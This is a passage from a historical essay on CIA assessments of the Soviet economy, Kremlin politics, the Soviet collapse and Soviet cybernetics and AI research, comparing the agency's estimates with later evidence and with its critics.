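| From labour growing 2% a year (2 × 0.75) | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| From capital growing 8% a year (8 × 0.25) | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Left over: factor productivity | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |

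Labour and capital grow as fast as before, so the whole slowdown appears in the last row. To return to 6.5 per cent growth through investment alone, the country would have to increase its capital by 16 per cent a year, doubling it in less than five years. Investment would take a growing share of output, leaving less for consumers and the military. Bergson called this problem "the very heart" of Soviet economic difficulties.

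The last row also includes any error in the other three rows or in the weights. In March 1970 CIA analysts tried a formula in which extra capital becomes less useful as each worker gets more of it. If the weights in the later period were 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for capital, the same growth in workers and machines would account for 2.6 points, and productivity would contribute 1.9 points instead of 1.0. Diminishing returns to investment would then explain about half of the apparent fall in productivity. Economists inside and outside the agency argued over the right formula without reaching agreement, and the CIA went back to the simpler one. The two versions led to similar advice, because under both of them building more factories was unlikely to restore fast growth.

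### What the CIA found about growth

In December 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet industrial growth had slowed from 8.6 per cent a year in 1956–59 to 6.7 per cent in 1960–63. Its analysts had found a month earlier that factor productivity in industry was growing by about 2 per cent a year, down from nearly 5 per cent in the late 1950s.

The agency's analysts were slower to find the cause of the slowdown. In January 1964 the agency blamed much of it on military spending, which Moscow could have cut. By 1970 its analysts had rejected this explanation. By their figures, defence had taken a larger share of output in the 1950s, when growth was fast, and investment's share had risen since. They and their university colleagues now blamed the system itself. They argued that Moscow had already used the easiest resources and copied the simplest foreign technology, and that central planners could not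 run a complicated modern economy efficiently. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018) argues that economists had developed most of this analysis by the late 1960s, while Soviet growth still looked respectable.

The table gives the CIA's successive estimates of average annual growth, compiled in Trachtenberg (2014), a draft of the same article. The last row covers the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies.

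| | 1951–55 | 1956–60 | 1961–65 | 1966–70 | 1971–75 | 1976–79 | 1981–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1967 estimate | 6.8% | 6.4% | 4.7% | | | | |
| Soviet Union, 1982 estimate | 5.5% | 5.9% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 3.7% | 3.0% | |
| Soviet Union, 1990 estimate | 4.9% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1.9% (1976–80) | 1.8% |
| United States | 4.2% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 2.3% | 4.4% | |
| All OECD | | | 5.2% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 4.0% | |

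All three sets of estimates show Soviet growth slowing, but they differ on when. The 1967 figures put the sharp drop in the early 1960s. Later revisions lowered the estimates for the 1950s but barely changed those for the early 1960s, so most of the decline moved to the years after 1970. The analysts who raised the alarm in 1964 were right that growth was slowing but overestimated how far it had already fallen. Their data also included two unusually bad harvests.

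The forecasts can be compared with the 1990 estimates in the same way.

| Forecast made in | Period | Forecast growth per year | 1990 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 1953–75 | 4.2% to 4.8% | about 4.6% (1951–75) |
| 1960 | 1960s | about 6% | about 4.9% |
| 1977 | 1980s | 2% to 3.5% | 1.8% (1981–85) |
| 1979 | 1981–85 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 1982 | 1980s | under 2% | 1.8% (1981–85) |

Noren's chapter gives the 1954 growth forecast as 4.2 or 5.2 per cent, and compares it with a 1982 estimate of 5.1 per cent. But in the summary that Noren reproduces elsewhere, the range is 4.2 to 4.8 per cent, and the analysts call growth of 5 per cent or more unlikely. The dollar totals in the summary also fit 4.8. On either version, the forecast was close to the average growth rate, but the analysts did not anticipate the slowdown. They expected efficiency to keep improving slightly, and by the early 1970s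 it was falling.

Six years later, the agency had more data and more practice, but its forecast was less accurate. It predicted that Soviet output would grow by 80 per cent in the 1960s, but by its own later figures output grew by 60 to 65 per cent. Its forecasts from the late 1970s onwards were more accurate, and more pessimistic than those of many outside experts. One observer wrote at the time that most analysts were "highly skeptical" that growth would fall as low as 2 per cent.

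The CIA also produced the 1990 estimates, so they are not an independent test. But in 1965 the Soviet economist Abel Aganbegyan called the CIA's picture of his country's economy "absolutely accurate", and Yuri Andropov, who led the country from 1982 to 1984, trusted the agency's figures more than Soviet ones. Angus Maddison, an authority on historical national accounts, wrote in 1998 that the CIA's growth estimates were "the best documented and most reasonable estimates we have".

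### Moynihan's charge

As the Soviet economy fell apart, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York accused the CIA of having misled presidents for decades by exaggerating the economy's growth and putting its size at about three times the true figure. He said the United States had therefore gone into debt in the 1980s to arm itself against a country that was already collapsing. Moynihan said he had seen in 1979 that Soviet growth was coming to a halt, but that the intelligence agencies "kept reporting that the economy was soaring!" He wanted to abolish the CIA, and newspapers repeated his account as established fact.

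On growth, Moynihan was right about the late 1950s but wrong about the years that followed. In 1959 Allen Dulles, then director of the CIA, told Congress that Soviet industry might keep growing by 8 or 9 per cent a year and leave the American lead "dangerously narrowed" by 1970. But in 1977 the agency published a paper describing a marked slowdown in the 1980s as "almost inevitable", and its director, Stansfield Turner, repeated the warning to Congress four years in a row. The economic figures in Moynihan's 1979 article were close to the CIA's, and Trachtenberg suspects they came from the agency.

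Moynihan relied mainly on Turner, who wrote in 1991 that neither he nor his analysts had concluded that "eventually something had to give". But Turner had told a congressional committee in 1979 that low growth could squeeze Soviet resources "to the point where something has to give". Hardly anyone compared the two statements, though both were public.

In 1991 a committee of outside economists, chaired by James Millar of George Washington University, reviewed the CIA's record for the House intelligence committee. It judged most of the reports on Soviet growth and development up to 1988 "accurate, illuminating, and timely". Millar said the agency had given policymakers the kind of information they needed. The committee's report appeared in an economics journal as Berkowitz, Berliner and Gregory (1993), *An Evaluation of the CIA's Analysis of Soviet Economic Performance, 1970-90*. The reviewers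 included members of the community whose work was under review, such as Joseph Berliner, a leading specialist on the Soviet economy.

The RAND economist Charles Wolf was less impressed, and at the 2001 Princeton conference he gave the CIA a strong B for scholarship and a strong C for accuracy. He thought the agency had overestimated Soviet growth by at least a couple of percentage points a year, partly because its analysts took the planned economy's viability for granted and paid too little attention to poor-quality goods and low morale. If Wolf is right, the economy barely grew in the early 1980s, but the CIA was still right that growth was slowing.

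### How large the economy was

Moynihan had a better case on size, although his own figure was probably further from the truth than the CIA's.

| Source | Soviet output as a share of American output | How far this makes the CIA too high |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, in 1984 | 58% in 1975; 55% in 1983 | |
| Noren | At least 40%, where the CIA had 50% | At most 25% |
| Maddison, in 2009 | About 45% around 1975 | About 30% |
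| Wolf | At most 30%, where the CIA had about 50% | At least 65% |
| Moynihan | About a third of the CIA's figure | About 200% |

The CIA warned that its ratios were an upper limit, because it could not fully allow for the poor quality of Soviet goods. Most people who quoted the ratios left out the warning, and the agency's habit of publishing a single averaged figure made this easier. Millar's committee called the agency's dollar estimates misleading and its geometric means meaningless. Noren replies that there was no credible alternative. Publishing the rouble and dollar ratios side by side would at least have shown readers how uncertain the comparison was.

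Trachtenberg concludes that the CIA's figures were probably too high, but nowhere near three times too high. He argues that a country as poor as Moynihan's estimate implied could not have built the Soviet armed forces. That is a reasonable objection to the most extreme estimates, but it does not help to choose between 30 and 45 per cent.

The economist Abraham Becker, also of RAND, thought many critics had confused the size of the economy with the standard of living. The CIA never described Soviet citizens as prosperous. It put their consumption per person in 1983 at a third of the American level, and in 1989 it said the Soviet economy resembled Mexico's or Brazil's in many respects. Becker also blamed William Casey, the CIA's director under President Reagan, for giving policymakers his own view of the Soviet Union, which sometimes differed sharply from his analysts'.

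### The estimates of military spending

The CIA's weakest economic work concerned the military budget, which Moscow kept secret. In May 1976 the agency raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1970 from 29 billion roubles to between 40 and 50 billion. Defence now appeared to take 11 to 13 per cent of GNP instead of less than 8 per cent. About 90 per cent of the increase came from new information about prices, which meant that the same tanks and missiles cost the Soviet economy far more than analysts had thought.

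The CIA then missed a change in the other direction. Until 1982 it kept reporting that defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year. When its analysts re-examined the estimates, they found that weapons purchases had been flat since the mid-1970s. Senior CIA and Pentagon officials resisted the new figures, which came during Reagan's military build-up. Millar's committee criticised the defence estimates for their thin data and questionable methods, and Becker thought the two revisions had a "disastrous impact" on the agency's reputation. Wolf believed the true defence burden was close to 25 per cent of Soviet GNP.

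So Moynihan could have made a stronger argument from the defence figures than from the growth figures. For several years the CIA overstated how fast Soviet military spending was rising, while Washington was deciding how much to spend in response. But if Wolf is right, the agency also understated total spending. Noren argues that without the CIA's estimates, officials would have relied on rival calculations with growth rates above 10 per cent, and the United States would have spent even more.

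### What university scholars contributed

The CIA could not have started as quickly without Bergson. His group's methods were available by the early 1950s, before Congress passed Title VI, so they did not come from the later programme of language and area centres. The work needed people who knew both economics and Russian. Someone who knew only Russian would hardly have recognised Molotov's remark about wages as useful evidence.

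Professors also did much of the thinking about why growth was slowing. Bergson was cautiously optimistic about the Soviet economy in 1961, because its leaders could order as much investment as they liked, but he soon changed his mind. Gregory Grossman of Berkeley argued in 1962 that a modern economy was too complex to run without markets. Soviet economists seemed exuberant to Berliner when he visited in the late 1950s, but he found them gloomy when he returned in 1967.

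Some of the most alarming evidence came from outside the CIA's accounts. Christopher Davis and the demographer Murray Feshbach reported in 1980 that infant mortality had risen by more than half during the 1970s. Life expectancy for Soviet men fell from 67 years in 1964 to about 62 in 1982, and Feshbach blamed much of the decline on alcohol. The CIA had paid little attention to such subjects. GNP could easily grow while health worsened, since vodka production counts as output.

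Soviet émigrés were another neglected source. Becker thought American specialists had not taken their accounts of the economy seriously enough, because the two groups distrusted each other. The same prejudice had kept émigrés out of many university jobs in the 1940s and 1950s.

Engerman is more critical of the economists than Trachtenberg is. He thinks their part of Soviet studies peaked in the early 1960s, then declined and failed to help other scholars understand what was happening. Trachtenberg's evidence shows that the economists published the right analysis, but not whether colleagues in other departments absorbed it. The government's own effort also shrank. The CIA had eight or nine analysts following the Soviet bloc's chemical industries in the 1950s and two in the 1980s.

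### How presidents used the figures

Politicians noticed the estimates most when they were frightening. In the first televised debate of 1960, John F. Kennedy said that Soviet output was only 44 per cent of America's, but he did not want to see it reach 60 or 70 per cent. He used the comparison to call for faster growth and a more active policy.

In January 1964 the CIA announced that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5 per cent in 1962 and 1963, which Time magazine compared with 5.5 per cent in the United States. Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to brief the NATO allies on the slowdown, partly to discourage them from lending Moscow money. At the CIA's press conference, reporters seemed more interested in why the agency was publicising the figures than in the figures themselves.

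CIA analysts gave Reagan a similar message during the transition in 1980, telling him that the Soviet leaders were "in a lot of trouble". He was less receptive when the analysis conflicted with his policy. In early 1982 the agency told officials that American sanctions would not stop Moscow from delivering gas to Western Europe through a new pipeline from Siberia, but Reagan extended the sanctions that June. Noren believes that another CIA briefing that year had more effect, helping to cool official interest in limiting Western loans. Analysts had calculated that such limits would make little difference to what the Soviet Union could import after 1985.

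The Pentagon was the most consistent user of the estimates, especially the comparisons of what Soviet and American forces would cost in dollars. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger used these comparisons in 1975 to argue for a larger budget, and later administrations did the same. Robert Gates, then in charge of the CIA's analysis, distrusted the dollar figures and tried to stop producing them in the early 1980s, but the Pentagon and Congress insisted on them. Demand weakened in the late 1980s, when Soviet military spending began to fall, and the agency quietly dropped the series.

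## Reading Kremlin politics and the Soviet collapse

Specialists in Soviet politics had less to work with than economists, who could at least start from published Soviet figures. The party's leaders argued in private and treated open opposition as a crime against the party, so analysts studied what the leaders allowed to be printed and how they behaved in public, a practice known as Kremlinology.

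Some clues were easy to see. When Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's former police chief, missed an opera that the other leaders attended in 1953, even Western newspapers speculated about his fate. Others took more work. CIA researchers traced which generals had served with which politicians, because a leader's old colleagues tended to rise with him. Speeches could reveal disagreements over policy, as when Leonid Brezhnev complained in the mid-1960s that defence was "a great burden for the budget" just as military spending began to climb.

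In the early 1950s the CIA took a few political analysts off daily reporting so they could study the Soviet leadership in depth. Garthoff's *Analyzing Soviet Politics and Foreign Policy*, a history published by the CIA, describes their "CAESAR" papers, eight of which appeared in the summer of 1953. The analysts had some secret reports and intercepted messages but relied heavily on official announcements and the Soviet press. They were also free to contradict the agency. One argued that Stalin had been unable to imagine anyone succeeding him, whereas the official Estimates had portrayed him as carefully preparing an heir.

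### A capital letter in Pravda

The best-documented success belongs to Myron Rush, who started out as a CIA economist. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Kremlinologist and Former Professor Myron Rush Dies at 96* (2018) credits him with working out in 1957 that Nikita Khrushchev had won the struggle to succeed Stalin. Rush explained his method in *A Neglected Source of Evidence*.

In November 1955 the Soviet press printed a telegram from a New Zealand official named Holyoake, who had addressed Khrushchev as "general secretary", Stalin's old title. Khrushchev was only "first secretary", and officially he shared power with his colleagues. Holyoake had made a mistake, but Soviet editors did not have to publish it. Rush hypothesized that Khrushchev wanted Stalin's office and its powers.

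If that was right, Stalin's title should have been a delicate subject ever since his death in March 1953, and Khrushchev's own title even more so. Rush spent a few weeks checking, and found that:

- Stalin's obituaries had left the title out.
- Soviet newspapers had not printed it once between his death and the telegram.
- Reference works disagreed about whether he had held the post until he died or given it up in October 1952.
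- A few weeks after the telegram, the party journal *Kommunist* mentioned that Stalin had been general secretary, for the first time since his death.
- In May 1955 *Pravda* had changed Khrushchev's title from *pervi sekretar* to *Pervi sekretar*, with a capital letter.

In 1956 the party's Central Committee elected Khrushchev under the capitalised title, having elected him without the capital in 1953. This made it harder to believe that the capital letter was only a change of house style. Khrushchev also became premier in March 1958, which Rush counted as further confirmation. Rush was right about Khrushchev's ambition but less clearly right about the office he wanted, since Khrushchev never took the title of general secretary, which Brezhnev revived in 1966.

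Even without the capital letter, CIA analysts could see that Khrushchev was ahead. CIA's *From the July Plenum (1955) to the 20th Party Congress* describes him as "unquestionably 'number one'" after he defeated the premier, Georgi Malenkov, in January 1955, though without the full support of his colleagues. Rush added evidence that Khrushchev was not content to be first among equals. Rush expected such signals because leaders who could not campaign openly still had to tell lower-level officials whom to back. His *Khrushchev and the Stalin Succession* (1957) concluded that power had spread well beyond the top leadership since Stalin's death. In June 1957 most of the ruling Presidium tried to remove Khrushchev, and the much larger Central Committee saved him.

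Rush wrote his account after Khrushchev had won, and researchers who look for hidden messages tend to find some. He knew this, and insisted that nobody could interpret a symbol without first having a view of the political situation. The work also needed good Russian, because an English translation would probably have printed "First Secretary" both before and after May 1955.

### The wrong successors

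In an April 1982 paper, the CIA's Soviet office named Andrei Kirilenko and Konstantin Chernenko as the most likely successors to the ailing Brezhnev. Immediately after the paper came out, Yuri Andropov moved from the KGB, the security service, to the party secretariat. He became leader when Brezhnev died that November.

The mistake was reasonable, because the secretariat ran the party's staff and had produced the previous two leaders, and Andropov had spent 15 years outside it. His transfer to the secretariat was the sort of appointment that Kremlinologists knew how to interpret, but it came too late to be included in the paper. Chernenko did become leader in 1984, after Andropov died.

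Reading the press closely can't reveal a decision that the leaders haven't made yet, or one that some of them are hiding from the others. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him without warning in October 1964. A week later, CIA's *The President's Intelligence Review* (1964) advised that "all bets should still be hedged". On December 31, CIA's *The Soviet Political Scene* (1964) was still reviewing the reasons for his fall.

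### Two pictures of the Soviet system

Analysts made a different kind of mistake when they assumed the Soviet system would not change. In 1958 Abbott Smith, a senior CIA official, reviewed seven years of Estimates on the Soviet Union. He blamed the worst errors, all of them political, on "resistance to the idea that change and development would occur". He wrote that the agency had formed a picture of the country and then made every event fit it.

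Many university specialists held a similar view. Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski set it out in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), which grouped the Soviet Union with Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy as a new kind of dictatorship. Such a state had an official ideology, a single mass party, a police force that ruled by terror, a centrally run economy, and a monopoly of both weapons and the media. Power ran from the top down, so the politics worth studying took place among a handful of leaders. People who held this view expected the regime to go on much as before, without gradually becoming freer, unless it lost a war or its leaders relaxed their grip. CIA researchers considered that last possibility in 1956, asking whether the party could give up "permanent tension" without undermining its own dictatorship.

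From the 1970s, younger scholars, many of them social historians, attacked the totalitarian model, mainly over its account of the 1930s. Sheila Fitzpatrick, in *Education and Social Mobility in the Soviet Union* (1979), showed that Stalin's regime had promoted many workers into technical and managerial jobs, which gave them good reason to support it. J. Arch Getty, in *Origins of the Great Purges* (1985), argued that Moscow had weak control over local party organisations and that the purges grew partly out of this disorder. Opponents accused these historians of playing down the terror and Stalin's responsibility for it.

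If society could influence the state, the state might change as society did. Moshe Lewin applied this idea to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in *The Gorbachev Phenomenon* (1988), arguing that they came about because an urban, educated population had outgrown its political system.

Neither side's account fits the Soviet collapse especially well. The social historians could explain why so many people wanted reform, including people inside the party, but those who expected the system to reform itself successfully were wrong. Believers in the totalitarian model were right that relaxing control would be dangerous for the regime. They found it much harder to explain why Gorbachev, who had spent his career in the party, would relax it or give up Eastern Europe without using force.

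### What US intelligence wrote about Gorbachev

From 1981, most of the CIA's political, economic and military analysts of the Soviet Union worked in one Office of Soviet Analysis. The office published its own papers and contributed to National Intelligence Estimates, which it had to negotiate with the Pentagon's agencies, the State Department and others. The table's quotations come from Garthoff and from two collections of declassified documents, MacEachin's *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* and Fischer's *At Cold War's End*.

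| Year | CIA's Soviet office | Agreed Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | September: Gorbachev has identified "the very tasks the economy has never done well" | November: social tensions could threaten the regime at "some unforeseeable future time" |
| 1986 | April: no "fundamental challenge to regime control" likely in the 1980s | September: nothing "obliges Gorbachev to compromise substantially" on arms control in the next two years |
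| 1987 | July: the party might carry out "an abrupt about-face, discarding Gorbachev along the way" | November: Gorbachev believes he must change the system, "not just tinker at the margins" |
| 1988 | June: "a good chance" of unilateral defence cuts by the end of the decade | November: an agreement to cut forces in Europe "could take years" |
| 1989 | April: nationalist movements "could threaten to tear the system apart"; September: Gorbachev's long-term chances "doubtful at best" | November: the turmoil "will be manageable" without severe repression |
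| 1990 | March: reform is "at a critical juncture" and instability is likely to continue | November: the "old communist order is in its death throes" |
| 1991 | April: a coup is possible but would probably fail; May: the political system "is doomed" | July: a revolution "probably will sweep the Communist Party from power" within five years |

The Soviet office was usually ahead of the Estimates, sometimes far ahead. In June 1988, after reading Soviet military theorists and civilian experts argue in print about how large the armed forces needed to be, its analysts concluded that Gorbachev might well cut his forces without waiting for the West. The November Estimate predicted that Moscow would prefer mutual cuts, which would preserve its advantage in numbers. A few weeks later, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut half a million troops unilaterally.

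The gap between the CIA's Soviet analysts and the other agencies was widest in the autumn of 1989. A September paper from the CIA's Soviet office identified ethnic violence and secession as the gravest dangers, and named the Baltic republics, the Caucasus and eventually Ukraine as places where Moscow might use force. Two months later, the other agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that Gorbachev would probably cope. John Helgerson, the CIA's head of analysis, dissented in the Estimate, seeing a "significant chance" that Gorbachev would "progressively lose control of events".

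Experts could also read the same reforms in opposite ways. William Odom, the general who ran the National Security Agency and a serious student of Soviet affairs, dissented from the November 1987 Estimate. He thought Gorbachev wanted to revive the party, not the country, and that reform was an excuse for a purge. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, wrote that same month that Gorbachev would probably outlast his adversaries at home and abroad. Yet according to Brzezinski, Odom had written in the late 1970s that internal problems could bring down the Soviet Union before the end of the century.

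By 1991 the two series nearly agreed, and both were too slow. The party lost power within weeks of the July Estimate, after a failed coup by hardliners in August. In September the agencies declared the Soviet Union and its communist system "dead", but according to Fischer they still did not foresee 15 separate countries. The union formally ended in December.

### The charge of failure and the defence

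Senator Moynihan said the CIA had failed in its "single, overriding defining mission". The columnist William Safire accused it of not warning the president and Congress of an "inexorable" Soviet collapse. Richard Pipes also blamed academics, writing in 1995 that more academic and government specialists had studied the Soviet Union than had ever studied any other country, yet they were "utterly unprepared" for its end.

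Douglas MacEachin, who ran the Soviet office from 1984 to 1989, answered with excerpts from 36 documents, meant to show that the agency had reported economic decline, social decay and growing political instability for well over a decade. He admitted that it had not described the breakup as inevitable or predicted its form and date. He argued that it had no reason to, because Gorbachev might never have come to power, Boris Yeltsin might not have been in a position to resist the coup, and the army might have acted differently.

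In *The CIA Vindicated*, published in The National Interest, Bruce Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson went further and wrote that the intelligence agencies "did not fail to predict the Soviet collapse". (Bruce Berkowitz is not the economist who helped review the CIA's growth figures.) They compared the task to predicting an attack, where analysts notice a long-term danger, then a nearer one, and finally signs that the attack is about to happen. They thought the CIA did well and that its Soviet office was the most worried of all. They blamed the myth of failure partly on secrecy and partly on critics who did not read the documents once they were released.

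Most of the defence comes from people with a stake in the verdict. MacEachin was defending his own office. Fischer worked on the CIA's history staff, the agency published Garthoff's history, and Gates and the former acting director Richard Kerr also defended its record. Richelson was an outsider, but the officials who had written the assessments were among his and Berkowitz's main sources. The documents are real, and anyone can check the quotations. The selection is more open to question, because Fischer's collection concentrates on 1989 to 1991, when the crisis was already becoming obvious.

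The most damaging testimony came from MacEachin himself, who told Congress just after Gorbachev's speech in December 1988 that the CIA had "never really looked at the Soviet Union as a political entity" in which pressure for political transformation might be building. He said that if such a study had existed, he would not have published it, because "people would have been calling for my head". He was probably too harsh on his own analysts, who had produced a long paper on social tensions in 1986. But that paper concluded that the regime could contain those tensions for the foreseeable future.

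MacEachin also thought communication between the CIA and policymakers had been poor at best. But by 1989 the White House was paying attention. Gates had become deputy national security adviser, and the CIA's pessimism persuaded him to ask Condoleezza Rice, the Soviet specialist on the White House staff, to start planning secretly for a Soviet collapse. The National Security Council also requested the April 1991 paper that discussed a coup.

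### Decline, collapse and timing

Much of this argument comes from treating three questions as one. The CIA saw the decline and reported unrest as well as slowing growth. In 1983 its analysts counted over 280 strikes, demonstrations and other incidents of unrest since 1970. Language training helped them find such evidence, but interpreting the economy depended at least as much on knowledge of economics. More Russian speakers would probably have made only a modest difference.

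The agency was late to see that the Soviet Union might break up. Its 1985 and 1986 papers treated a breakup as possible only in the distant future, and the first clear warning in the declassified documents dates from April 1989. Better area training could have helped most here. According to Fischer, the Estimates tended to give too much weight to economic trouble and too little to nationalism, and American universities had long neglected the non-Russian republics. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister and a Georgian, worried about the national minorities far more than Gorbachev did. When the Polish communists lost the election of June 1989, he and an aide concluded that Moscow would lose its allies and that the Soviet Union would then break apart, starting with the Baltic republics. American specialists who knew Georgia or Lithuania as well as others knew Moscow might have warned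 of a breakup sooner, provided their managers were willing to publish the warning.

Training could have done very little to help analysts predict the date of the Soviet collapse. Shortly before Chernenko died in March 1985, the American embassy in Moscow reported speculation that Viktor Grishin, the city's party boss, had become the favourite to succeed him. A prominent American academic had just returned from a visit with the same view, but the job went to Gorbachev.

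## Tracking Soviet computing and artificial intelligence

Kremlinologists had to rely on small clues such as telegrams and capital letters, but analysts of Soviet computing had almost too much to read. From the late 1950s, Soviet scientists published many plans for thinking machines and automated factories in books, journals and newspapers. CIA analysts judged the laboratory research fairly well. But some also persuaded senior officials that Moscow was about to run its whole economy through a national computer network, and the Soviets never built one.

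### What cybernetics meant in the Soviet Union

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced cybernetics in 1948 as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off. Wiener thought bodies, machines and societies kept themselves stable in much the same way. By the 1960s Soviet scientists were using the word far more broadly, for computing, automatic control, artificial intelligence, mathematical economics, and parts of biology and linguistics.

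In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked cybernetics as "a modish pseudo-science" and, inconsistently, as a tool of American military planning. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes its recovery in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). Sobolev, Kitov and colleagues wrote the first favourable account of cybernetics in the Soviet scientific press, and Cosmonaut magazine published a translation as *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022). After Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956 and loosened political control over science, cybernetics soon became respectable.

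Supporters of cybernetics had several reasons to make large claims for it. Many younger scientists admired computers because the machines seemed objective, unlike the philosophers who had policed science under Stalin. The name "cybernetics" also gave cover to people in suspect fields. Geneticists, whose subject the regime had suppressed, could call their work "biological cybernetics", and economists who wanted to use mathematics could call theirs "economic cybernetics".

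The boldest proposals concerned economic planning. Anatoly Kitov, the main author of that first favourable paper, wanted "a single automated system of control of the national economy". Regional computer centres would collect and process figures from factories and send them along a national network, so that planners could keep adjusting the economy in response. In October 1961 the Academy of Sciences published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, shortly before a Communist Party congress that adopted a new party programme promising wide use of computers in industry, planning and management. Presenting cybernetics as a science that would help to build communism presumably made it harder to ban and easier to fund.

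### The CIA's study of Soviet AI

In 1964 the CIA completed *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, a secret study that it released in 2018. Its analysts relied chiefly on Soviet publications available by 1 May 1964. They covered five subjects:

- search, in which a machine tries out possible solutions to a problem
- pattern recognition, such as reading letters
- learning from examples
- planning and induction, in which a machine works out an approach in advance or builds its own model of its surroundings
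- models of the brain

They concluded that Soviet work on search, pattern recognition and learning "compares favorably with US advances". Planning and induction were at an early stage in both countries, and Soviet researchers were giving brain modelling a lot of attention.

The study describes, for example, experiments by Mark Ayzerman, an engineer at an automation institute in Moscow. Ayzerman wanted a machine to recognise handwritten digits without anyone specifying which features to use. He treated each image as a point in a space with many dimensions. His colleague E. M. Braverman had proposed that images of the same digit would cluster together in such a space, with gaps between the clusters for different digits.

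Ayzerman tried two ways of finding the gaps. In the first, the machine drew random boundaries through the space, then erased the parts that did not separate different digits. After training on 40 examples of each of five digits, it identified 83 to 89 per cent of new examples correctly, and more elaborate training raised this to 98 per cent. In the second, each training example had an influence that faded with distance, and the machine gave a new image the label with the strongest influence at the image's position in the space. With ten training examples per digit, it correctly identified every test image when Ayzerman used five digits, and 85 per cent when he used all ten. The CIA's analysts noticed that an American device for identifying sonar contacts used a very similar method, which a translator with no mathematics would have been unlikely to spot.

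The analysts acknowledged that it was hard to compare the two countries. American researchers belonged to rival schools and had no agreed standards. An expert who found no Soviet work on a favourite approach would call the Soviets backward, while an opponent of that approach would say they had avoided a dead end. Some Soviet papers were known in the West only by their titles. In the study of self-organising systems, which improve their own methods as they run, the analysts put the Soviets two to three years behind as of 1961. They based this estimate on papers from a 1961 symposium in Kiev, which were similar in topic and level of achievement to papers from a 1959 American conference. This measure is crude because it depends on when the two countries happened to hold their conferences, but readers could see where the figure came from.

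CIA analysts also noticed a political change. At a Moscow conference in June 1962, about 1,000 specialists argued openly about whether a machine could think. The physiologist P. K. Anokhin said machines could solve only the problems people had set them. Viktor Glushkov, the head of cybernetics in Ukraine, replied that some machines already posed new problems for themselves while working on old ones. The analysts called such debates "rare and significant examples of intellectual freedom in the USSR".

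The study's description of the research was probably fair, but it left out ordinary digital computing, where the Soviet Union was much weaker. Two years later, in *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), CIA analysts blamed Soviet computing's troubles on poor manufacturing rather than a lack of scientific skill. The best new Soviet computer, the BESM-6, could perform up to a million operations a second, but its input and output equipment matched American models that had been on sale for six years. So "compares favorably" applied to ideas and small experiments, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the Soviet Union could build and use AI systems as well as the United States could.

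The analysts were cautious about AI's future, calling it a "far-out" field whose potential nobody could yet evaluate. They added that a "relatively monolithic system" like the Soviet one would benefit if AI ever greatly improved economic or strategic planning.

### The alarm in Washington

Other CIA staff had been far less cautious. In August 1961 the agency's senior researchers on communism reported that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to "the shaping of society as a whole". The CIA set up a special group on Soviet cybernetics under John J. Ford, and the group warned that automation might make Soviet industry productive enough to disrupt world markets.

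On 15 October 1962 Ford gave an informal talk at the home of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. The audience included Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother. Ford warned that the Soviet commitment to a "fundamentally cybernetic strategy in the construction of communism" was a serious threat. According to Gerovitch, the listeners were captivated until news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba.

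The missile crisis distracted them only briefly. On 17 October Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on the subject. Three days later Schlesinger told Robert Kennedy that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give Moscow "a tremendous advantage". He warned that "self-teaching computers" might control whole groups of Soviet industries by 1970, and that "we are finished" if the United States continued to neglect cybernetics.

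Schlesinger raised the matter with President Kennedy in November, and Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' efforts. Wiesner, an electrical engineer who regarded Norbert Wiener as his mentor, set up a panel that included the mathematician John Tukey, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, and Willis Ware, a computer engineer at RAND. Arrow was unimpressed by Soviet mathematical planning even before the panel existed. In a letter of 1 November 1962, he wrote that it amounted to no more than the similar work American corporations were collectively doing. The Soviets were collecting a great deal of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to make good use of it.

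Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who took part in the panel's work, later recalled that its members had told Wiesner the CIA's report was "a fairy story". Simon joked that they had been "too honest", since a frightening answer would have brought American AI research all the money it could use. Wiesner thought the idea of a "cybernetics gap" was ridiculous. He visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to check, and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

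By then the panel had stopped meeting, because Kennedy was dead and Wiesner had resigned. The CIA continued its warnings. In February 1964 it sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about 100 people across the government, and that November Ford gave a public lecture at Georgetown University that alarmed some military officers. The head of the Air Force's foreign technology division wrote that a computerised system of rule might one day "be imposed upon us" from Moscow.

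The table compares three CIA reports with later evidence, mostly from Gerovitch. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow was responsible for developing the planned economic network.

| CIA report | What the analysts wrote | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| February 1964 | Architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the network's Moscow centre, on a site already chosen | The institute had a few crowded rooms and no computer; its own building was not ready until the mid-1970s |
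| January 1965 | Regional groups of computer centres would be connected by 1967 | Most "centres" had a single machine and no connection to any other; the institute received its first computer in 1967 |
| October 1966 | 350 computer centres "might become nodes" in a national network | In 1968 the whole of Lithuania had nine computers |

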